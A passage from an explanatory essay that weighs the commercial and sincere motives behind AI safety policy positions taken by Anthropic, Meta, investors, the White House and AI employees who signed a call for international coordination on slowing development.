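Anthropic has gone further, with Dario Amodei wanting the government to be able to block models that fail third-party tests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes the company's call for a globally coordinated agreement to slow down or temporarily pause. Anthropic develops some of the most capable models, so a government veto could hurt it as much as any rival. Its early support for such measures is therefore fairly good evidence of sincere concern. Commercial interest may still play a part, since a leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together.

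Anthropic's position on copying matches its business interests more closely. In July 2026 it didn't sign an industry letter defending open models. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open weights but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on large amounts of another model's output. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, so it loses money if a competitor can copy those models' abilities cheaply. There is also a safety argument for a crackdown, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

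Meta has generally preferred promises to binding rules. It refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord, which has no penalties. In 2025 Meta also set up a political group to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. These choices fit Meta's interests, because its published safety commitments are less demanding than those of its main rivals and it would have more to change under a strict common standard. Zuckerberg may also sincerely believe that strict rules slow useful technology, and his public positions don't show which motive matters more.

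Investors are divided, but the best-funded lobbying has favoured lighter rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, opposed SB 1047. That position fits its interests, since start-ups have less money for compliance. In 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments, whose early backers also included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Shareholders more broadly have a lot to lose from a slowdown, since roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

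The White House wants one national standard in place of state laws, but it has preferred voluntary agreements to a statute that would set one. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House's June order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating models' risks, while OpenAI wanted the civilian scientists at CAISI to do it. Voluntary agreements and case-by-case restrictions let officials decide how to treat each company. A statute that imposed the same duties on every company would limit that freedom, which may be one reason the administration hasn't pushed harder for one.

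The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July instead asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They aren't asking any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing. An international effort would at least address rivals outside American law, a problem that neither a state nor Congress can solve alone.

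Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies. Many employees also own shares, and a slowdown that bound everyone could protect their companies' lead. Money is a less convincing motive for signatories such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race "to survive". The companies would give up more by supporting a law that let a government measure and limit how fast they develop their own models. No federal draft published so far sets such a general limit.
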